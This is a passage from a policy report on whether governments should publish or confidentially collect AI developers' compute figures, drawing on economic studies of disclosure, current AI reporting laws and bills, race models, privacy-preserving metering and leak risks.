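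Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, studied the same law and found that innovation rose at firms whose rivals revealed more after the change and fell at firms whose own secrets reached competitors. This is compatible with the increase in research spending that Hegde and colleagues found, because firms in a field with slow patent grants both revealed more and learned more. Hegde and colleagues estimated the combined effect of revealing and learning, which Kim and Valentine separate.

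A similar split could occur among AI developers, because a leader that published its compute would reveal more than it learned, while the opposite would be true of a laggard. If patents are a guide, disclosure would weaken the leader's incentive to innovate and strengthen the laggard's, which would narrow the gap between them.

However, patents are a poor guide to the size of this effect. A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a specialist to make it, so rivals can use what they read. Rivals could not use a compute filing to design a better model or to learn that they were duplicating each other's research. Most of the increase in citations, and probably much of the increase in research spending, came from technical knowledge that compute filings do not contain.

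### A regulator puts its files online

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve any product that might interfere with radio signals, from mobile phones to microwave ovens. Manufacturers send it photographs, circuit diagrams, and lists of the parts and frequencies the product uses. In 1998 it began putting these files on a public website. Before then, people could see them only by individual request.

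*Government Transparency and Innovation* (Trlifaj, 2025) collected the records of about 347,000 products and looked for those that used a new combination of frequencies. One was a remote control for cranes, which the American company Control Chief submitted in October 1998. Within five years, four more products used its frequency range, one from Control Chief and three from other companies. Trlifaj counted such follow-on products to see whether competitors took up new technologies more often once they could read the files online. The company that introduced a technology already knew it, so that company's follow-on products served as a comparison.

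Relative to that comparison, competitors' use of new technologies roughly doubled in the ten years after the launch. It increased both in the original type of product and in other types, so competitors were not just copying. The effect faded over several years. This comparison is less reliable than the one between patent twins, because wifi, 3G and deregulation were also changing the industry. Trlifaj controls for these changes, but competitors may have grown faster than originators for reasons unrelated to the website.

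Trlifaj is inconsistent about whether foreign or American competitors benefited more. The abstract says foreign competitors did, but the introduction says American firms benefited at least as much. The answer would matter to a government that wanted compute filings to inform domestic developers without helping foreign ones.

Of the studies in this section, this one covers the documents closest in legal form to compute filings, since companies had to submit them to a government body. The FCC only made it easier to see documents that were already open to the public. A compute report that a state would release on request might therefore have little effect until the state posted it online. But the FCC's files, like patents, show how a product works, so the doubling is weak evidence of how rivals would respond to electricity figures.

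### Concrete prices in Denmark

The Danish concrete market provides evidence on what happens when a government publishes numbers instead of technology. The few producers of ready-mixed concrete in each region gave customers secret discounts. The Danish competition authority thought the secrecy was a sign of weak competition. In 1993 it decided to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions.

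Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year of the first publication. They argue that publication let the firms compete less fiercely. They found little support for other explanations, such as a building boom or a lack of spare capacity. For example, they checked unemployment among construction workers in the county of Aarhus and concluded that no local upturn explained the rise.

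When discounts are secret, a firm can undercut its rivals and win customers before they notice. Once the authority publishes discounts, rivals can match them quickly, so a discount wins few customers and is hardly worth offering. Firms can therefore stop discounting without agreeing to do so. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, add that shared information can also help firms plan and buyers choose, so the effect of transparency depends on the market.

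Higher prices hurt Danish builders, but the same mechanism could be useful in an AI race. If developers could quickly see a rival speed up, each would gain less by speeding up and might be more willing to hold back. Abraham and colleagues' model of a pact between two countries relies on this kind of detection. The Danish case suggests that published figures can support restraint even without a formal pact.

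This works only if the published figure shows the move that rivals fear. A discount on a standard grade of concrete is easy to recognize. The equivalent moves in an AI race would be starting a much larger training run or skipping safety tests. A compute filing might reveal a larger run, but not skipped tests. Compute figures are also harder to compare than concrete prices.

Compute filings could also raise the price of AI services, as publication did for concrete. If a token tax led the government to publish the number of tokens each company sold and the revenue from them, anyone could calculate that company's average price per token. However, returns under the Casar bill might not include the number of tokens, and an electricity tax would reveal little about prices.

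The Danish result seems to conflict with the Nottingham experiment, in which information made players who shared a prize compete harder. Fallucchi and colleagues point out that their result resembles that of Huck and colleagues, who found that simulated markets became more competitive when firms could see each other's output and profits. Profits show which firm is doing best, and others copy it by expanding. The Danish authority instead published prices, which expose a firm that undercuts the others. The Danish figures also identified each firm, while the Nottingham screens labeled both rivals "OTHER", so players could not follow or punish a particular one.

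Published compute figures would identify the company or site, as in Denmark, but would measure scale, which is closer to output than to price. Investors also see some developers' revenue and costs. Rivals might copy the developers with the most compute and expand if those developers also earned the most. But the same figures might discourage each developer from growing faster if it mainly feared starting a round of expansion it could not win.

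### Hiding from rivals

Competitors usually prefer secrecy when they have the choice. In a follow-up to the Nottingham experiment, 30 new players in the winner-take-all contest could choose whether rivals saw their spending. Private and public spending cost the same and gave the same chance of winning. Players kept 70 percent of their spending private during the first 30 rounds and 88 percent during the last 30.

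This secrecy left the players worse off as a group. Groups in the follow-up spent 1,196 points per round in the last 30 rounds, compared with 752 in the groups where everyone saw everything, so each player was about 148 points per round worse off. No player could have fixed this alone, because revealing their own spending would not have shown them what the others spent. If AI developers are in the same position, voluntary disclosure will fail even where all of them would benefit from disclosure, and only a mandatory filing could achieve it.

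Firms also use legal exceptions to disclosure rules, especially cheap ones. Manufacturers could ask the FCC to keep some documents confidential by writing a letter and, in 1998, paying a fee of $130. According to Trlifaj, 9 percent of applications included such a request in 1993 and 71 percent did in 2003, though part of the increase came before the website opened in 1998. For one Samsung phone from 2000, 32 documents are online, but not the three that best explain the circuits, which Samsung withheld.

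Firms had to give up more for secrecy under the patent law. An applicant could keep an application from being published after 18 months only by giving up patent protection abroad. Hegde and colleagues found that just 8.6 percent of successful applicants between 2000 and 2003 did so. The two groups of firms had different products and secrets, but the contrast suggests that how much firms must give up to use an exception strongly affects how many use it.

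By this standard, the Warner bill's penalties might be too low. Even at the maximum daily rate, an operator that knowingly failed to report would owe $36.5 million a year for a single violation. A large developer might be willing to pay that to hide a site, although open defiance would also damage its relations with the government. It would probably first look for a legal way to avoid reporting, such as the bill's possible national security exemptions.

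An operator could also stay below the Warner bill's 25-megawatt threshold by building several smaller sites instead of one large one, unless regulators counted neighboring buildings as a single data center. After such a law took effect, an unusually large number of sites just below 25 megawatts would be a sign of avoidance.

A developer could avoid the Wyden proposal's test for large customers without building anything. The test applies to customers that use more than half of a data center, so the developer could rent 49 percent of each of several sites instead of all of one. The test would then not link the developer to any of those sites, though separate rules for sites it finances or guarantees might still apply.

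The largest developers have good reason not to split up their compute to stay below a threshold, because chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, which is faster and cheaper within one site. They are more likely to split up compute that serves customers, since small sites can answer queries separately. Filings would then miss more of a developer's customer business than of its training, and rivals that relied on the reported total would underestimate its scale.

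Some firms respond to competition by revealing more. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) studies a 2011 US law that gives a patent to the first inventor to file, which made patenting more of a race. Firms that were lagging in an area began to publish more scientific papers in it. Publishing an idea can prevent a rival from patenting it, so a laggard can use disclosure to limit what the leader wins. AI laggards could do something similar by releasing their models or methods openly. A developer that learned from a compute filing how far behind it was might therefore give away technology, which would affect the race more than the compute figure itself would.

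## Confidential reporting to regulators

A government that wanted compute figures without revealing them to rivals could require developers to report them confidentially. Governments have tried versions of this since 2023, mainly to keep track of dangerous models. None of these schemes is a tax, but they show which figures officials have asked for and how well those figures are legally protected from disclosure to rivals.

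### Thresholds in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento

The first American scheme asked for more compute data than any current one. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and owners of very large computing clusters. Developers training or planning a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe the work, their security measures and their safety tests. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic.

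The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Under that law, officials may not disclose what a company marks as confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. After a pilot survey, Commerce proposed in September 2024 to collect reports every quarter, including plans for the next six months. The department would have learned each company's scale and something about its next model without rivals seeing either. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a signal of lighter regulation.

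The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower than the American one. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or when it learns that the model will. At the chips' full rated speed, the 100-day training run imagined earlier would pass that threshold on its twelfth day but never reach the American one. The Commission's AI Office can also request documents that state the model's training compute and energy use. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

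The same law makes part of this public by requiring the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the legal category that 10^25 FLOP normally triggers. Competitors can infer that a listed model probably used at least that much compute. This reveals little about the leading developers, whose models passed the threshold long ago, but it could draw attention to a newcomer. The timing of a listing could matter more, because the notice may fall due while training is still under way, and a prompt listing could then reveal an unfinished model. The Commission can avoid this, because the Act sets no date for adding a model and requires the list to respect trade secrets.

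California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers, but does not require them to report how much compute they use. According to the California Assembly, developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each released model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use in-house. The state exempts these summaries from its public-records law. The office therefore learns about unreleased models but not how much compute went into them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on frameworks and incident reports that New York and Illinois have also passed.

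Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that a newer California bill would limit the share of compute that the five fastest-moving AI developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. To enforce them, it would need to know each developer's total compute and how much of it went to this work. If the state named the five developers, it would reveal which ones it thought were moving fastest, even if it kept their compute figures confidential.

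### Testing models instead of counting compute

Federal policy has since shifted from compute to capability. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a voluntary framework in June 2026 under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking skills. The order calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and precautions against insiders, and it does not ask for compute figures. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models for testing to the Commerce Department's Center for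 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Testing a model gives a regulator much better evidence of the gap between developers than a tax return does. But the test happens late, when the model is almost ready for release, and under this framework it covers only one kind of skill and only developers that volunteer. A regulator could get compute reports months earlier, although they would show only that a developer was growing.

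The order directs agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It leaves the agencies to decide whether a developer sees results only for its own models. If developers also saw results for other companies' models, they would learn directly about their rivals' progress.

Three bills show how differently Congress might handle the same problem: the House's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), the Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), and the July text of the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

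| Bill | What developers would hand over | Who would see it | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8094 | Compute used to train and operate each model, data sources, test results | Federal Trade Commission | The part that the commission selects |
| S. 5061 | The model itself, 21 days before release | NSA and outside testers | A registry of models |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Safety incidents; every three months, a summary of risks from in-house use | Commerce Department staff who need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | Names of large developers, safety frameworks, reports with trade secrets removed |

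H.R. 8094 is the only one of the three that calls for compute figures, and it could reveal more than any of the tax proposals. It covers training and operation, which the tax proposals mostly lump together, and applies to each model. The Federal Trade Commission would decide which figures to publish. Developers could redact information to protect security or comply with federal law, but the bill does not list trade secrets as a reason.

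Rivals can already test a released model. If its training compute were also published, they could work out how efficiently the developer turns compute into performance, which is the constant B in Jensen and colleagues' formula. They could then better predict how that developer's next model will perform from an estimate of its compute. An electricity return would not allow this, because it would not show how much of the power went into one model.

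Senator Warner's S. 5061 would reveal more about a developer's progress than about the scale of its training. The NSA would receive the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and could count its parameters. To estimate training compute, the agency would also need to know how much data the developer had used, since a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token of training data.

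Rivals might gain access to the model too. The bill would let companies that maintain information systems for operators of critical infrastructure test unreleased models in a secure facility. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell such systems, so they appear to qualify. The bill restricts what researchers may publish about the tests, but a company could benefit from what its staff saw without publishing anything.

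The registry in S. 5061 would add little. The bill describes it as a registry "of frontier models that are available to the public", which leaves unclear whether the registry itself would be public. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office, calls it a public registry. Either way, it would list models around the time of their release, when rivals could find out about them anyway, and the bill does not require entries to state a model's compute.

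The FRONTIER Act's published list would be a crude measure of developers' size. The July text defines a large developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Over the previous 36 months, it must also have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Nobody would learn anything new from OpenAI's listing, but a small company's first appearance would show that it had met all three thresholds.

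Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, so CAISI would probably have to measure it. The sponsors also want emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). With such powers, a regulator could intervene in a dangerous race as well as monitor it.

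### What a regulator could do with the figures

If secrecy holds, developers still have only private information, each knowing its own capability but not its rivals', while the regulator learns them all. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no regulator, but their formulas can show what one might add. In the earlier race between two developers with e = 1 and μ = 2, a regulator might see both capabilities and be able to force both developers to take every precaution, but only in some races, because intervention is burdensome. When it intervenes, both lose the same amount of performance, so the more capable developer still wins, and does so safely.

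The table gives the overall probability of disaster if the regulator picks either the races with the least capable leaders or those with the smallest gaps, and developers behave as before in the other races.

| Races in which the regulator steps in | Private information, least capable leaders | Private information, smallest gaps | Public information, smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 42% |
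| 10 percent | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| 44 percent | 9% | 14% | 8% |

In this case, confidential reporting is most valuable when the regulator has limited power to act on the reports, because secrecy is then safer than disclosure. If the regulator can intervene often, that advantage disappears. The races it leaves alone have wide gaps between developers, and developers that know the gap is wide are careful.

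The results also suggest that a regulator should look at each developer's capability as well as the gap between developers, since under private information weak winners are the most reckless. Real developers have rough estimates of their rivals and probably respond to the gap too, which would give the regulator reason to watch both. In either case it needs to know capability, and compute figures are a poor measure of that. It would do better to combine them with test results like those collected under Executive Order 14409.

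If the regulator stepped in only when two developers were close, each would learn from the order that it had a close rival. A binding rule would still slow them down, but advice to slow down might lead them to speed up. The regulator could hide its reasons by sometimes stepping in when the gap was wide, but this would also slow developers that were already careful.

Confidential reporting loses the calming effect of a publicly visible lead, which cut the risk from 40 to 10 percent in the earlier example of a distant rival. The regulator could privately tell a leader that it had room to slow down. But leaders would come to expect this message, and a leader that did not receive it would conclude that a rival was close behind.

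When e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if the figures are secret and 67 percent if they are public. A regulator that kept them secret would have to make one in seven races, chosen at random, completely safe just to bring the risk down to 67 percent.

### Ways to reveal less

A government worried about leaks could collect less precise figures. On the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers give the AI Office a model's training compute to two significant figures, but national authorities receive only the order of magnitude.

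Bands could also allow some publication. Suppose a government published only whether each developer had between 0.5 and 1 million H100-equivalents or between 1 and 2 million. By Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would all fall in the upper band, and rivals would learn almost nothing new about them. Bands would reveal more when a developer moved up. A developer whose compute tripled each year would cross a whole band in less than eight months. If the government updated the bands every quarter, rivals would know on the day of the change that this developer had between 1 and 1.3 times the amount at the border. A tax that rose at each border would also encourage developers to stop just below one.

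Another option is to collect figures promptly but publish only old, combined ones. SB 53 takes this approach to safety incidents, with anonymized yearly summaries from 2027. Under a rule of thumb that US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023, such statistics posed little danger if a third party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, and at least five firms contributed, none with more than 25 percent of the total. Epoch AI's five largest American developers would not meet the last condition, since OpenAI has about 28 percent of their combined compute and Google DeepMind about 26 percent. A government would have to include more companies or wait longer. The drawback is that researchers and voters would see the industry as it was a year or two ago.

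Cloud companies could report compute use instead of developers. They already meter the compute they sell, and they have less reason than a developer to understate how much the developer uses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on compute providers as well as developers, whereas SB 53 covers only developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that train large models, but it did not finish that rule under Biden.

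The drawback is that the largest cloud companies compete with some of their customers. They may not know what a customer's chips are doing. If a law made them report training separately from running models for users, they would have to find out, and so would learn more about a competitor's progress. It would be better for cloud companies to report only the hours and for developers to report how they used them. The regulator would add up the hours from all suppliers, which no single cloud company could do. Chips that a developer owned would need a separate report.

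Cryptography offers a more radical option, in which the tax authority checks a bill without seeing the readings behind it. Rial and Danezis designed such a system for household electricity in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (2011). Applied to a data center, it would work like this:

1. A tamper-resistant meter records the electricity used each month, x, and locks the number in a code, C = g^x × h^r. Here r is a random number that hides x, and g and h are fixed public values.
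2. The meter signs C and the operator sends it to the tax authority, which cannot work backward from C to x.
3. The operator multiplies each reading by that month's tax rate and adds up the results to get the bill, T. It does the same with the random numbers to get R.
4. The authority raises each C to the power of that month's rate and multiplies the results. If the bill is correct, the answer equals g^T × h^R.

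The method needs little computation because it only adds up meter readings. But under a flat rate, the bill reveals the year's total, so only the monthly pattern stays secret. Taxing different uses at different rates would hide more. If electricity for training were taxed at two cents per kilowatt-hour and other electricity at one cent, a bill of $3 million could correspond to any total from 150 million to 300 million kilowatt-hours. However, the meter would then have to distinguish training from other work, which an electricity meter cannot do.

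Proofs about training itself are much further from practical use. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters. Leading models have many thousands of times as many parameters and need many training steps.

A regulator that saw only proofs could collect the tax but would not know the gap between developers. A related technique, secure multiparty computation, could reveal that gap and nothing else. Each developer would split its figure into random-looking pieces and give them to several servers, which could then jointly calculate, for example, whether the two largest developers were within 10 percent of each other. Employers in Boston have used this method to measure pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. Estonia's tax authority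 tested a prototype that searched for fraud in companies' invoices, after the president had vetoed a reporting law partly over confidentiality. Estonia later introduced invoice reporting without using the technique. Nobody appears to have built either kind of system for compute, and both would still need accurate meters.

### Leaks, spies and staff who change jobs

An agency that held every leading developer's figures would be an attractive target for hackers. In 2023, hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into the email account of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department was about to start collecting reports on AI training. The next year, Chinese state hackers entered the Treasury's systems. Insiders can leak records too, as a contractor did with thousands of tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney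 general could ask to receive the reports, so they could leak from more places.

The damage would depend on what the agency stored. A stolen compute figure goes out of date within months, but stolen weights would give a rival the model itself, so the access in S. 5061 is a far greater risk than a tax return. A small chance of a leak does not cancel the benefit of secrecy. In the case with e = 1 and μ = 2, if leaks made the information public in one race in five, the risk of disaster would rise from 33 to 35 percent, still well below the 42 percent under full publicity. Foreign spying is harder to fit into this comparison because the thief would learn about American developers without revealing anything in return.

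People can also remember confidential figures and take them to a rival developer. Regulators need people who understand frontier AI, many of whom have worked for a developer or will later. S. 5061 would put experts from AI companies on a risk board that could hold closed sessions on proprietary business information. Its conflict-of-interest rule would keep them out of deliberations and votes that directly and materially benefit their employer, but it might not cover a discussion of a rival's model. Outside auditors raise a similar problem if one firm serves several developers. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so this problem may arise before Congress passes any bill.

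A waiting period before officials could join a developer would help most with compute figures, because they go out of date quickly. Knowledge of plans, methods and safety problems would stay useful for longer. Developers also hire each other's researchers, who know far more about their old employer than a regulator would, so hiring officials would add only a little to what rivals already learn.

### Public scrutiny and governments in a hurry

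If only officials see the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are doing their job. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained in a letter to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do or whether companies keep their safety promises. A secret compute register would not resolve that complaint. But the groups mainly ask for binding standards and independent tests, and a government could publish safety frameworks, test results and its own enforcement decisions without publishing anyone's compute. Bostrom's distinction between openness about safety and openness about capability supports this approach, although results from tests of dangerous skills would reveal information about both safety and capability.

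Residents near data centers have a stronger claim to the figures themselves. Warner's office argues that states and residents need accurate information on electricity and water to make decisions about new sites, and the disclosure rules in S. 5054 are meant to provide it. If a developer occupied a whole campus, its electricity use there would be public even if a tax authority kept the same number secret. Congress would have to choose between informing residents and keeping the figure confidential, or publish county totals, which would still reveal a site's use if it were the only large one in the county.

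A government may also be a competitor. Executive Order 14409 lists "global AI dominance" among the benefits of its cybersecurity policy, and a government with that aim might treat a small gap as a reason to go faster. It could press a lagging company to catch up, favor the leader in contracts, or relax safety rules for both because a foreign rival was close. In the race models, it would then be a racer with high enmity toward the foreign rival and private information about domestic companies.

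Congress could limit how agencies use the figures. The Census Bureau, for example, may use the answers it collects only for statistics. A rule that strict would stop a safety regulator from acting on what it learned, so lawmakers would need to list the permitted uses, such as ordering tests or enforcing a limit on compute. The president could still pressure the agency. But a government in a race would not necessarily be calmer without good figures, as the missile gap suggests.

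### A regulator run by the industry

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a proposal by leading AI companies for a self-regulatory organization, instead of a government agency, to oversee safety standards for frontier AI. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms and is itself supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to King & Spalding, reports indicate that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry.

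Such a body could attract better technical staff than a government agency and might get information that companies would resist giving to the state. But its members would be the rivals who are not supposed to see each other's figures. FINRA examines thousands of firms, so a board member from one of them learns little about any particular competitor. An AI version might have only five or ten important members, so even a report that hid names, such as "one member doubled its training compute this quarter", might be easy to match to a company.

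If the figures did reach the members, they would know more about each other, while everyone else would still not see the figures. Like the Danish concrete producers, the members might also compete less without any formal agreement, which might slow a dangerous race or simply keep prices high. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening, and antitrust authorities would have reason to object.

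The organization could reduce this problem by separating its examiners from its board. Examiners would see each company's figures, while board members from the industry would see only rules, budgets, and any totals that passed a test such as the p-percent rule. Many totals would fail the test because the organization would have so few member companies. The examiners could instead send company figures directly to a government supervisor, but the companies would face much the same risks of leaks and political pressure as under a public regulator.
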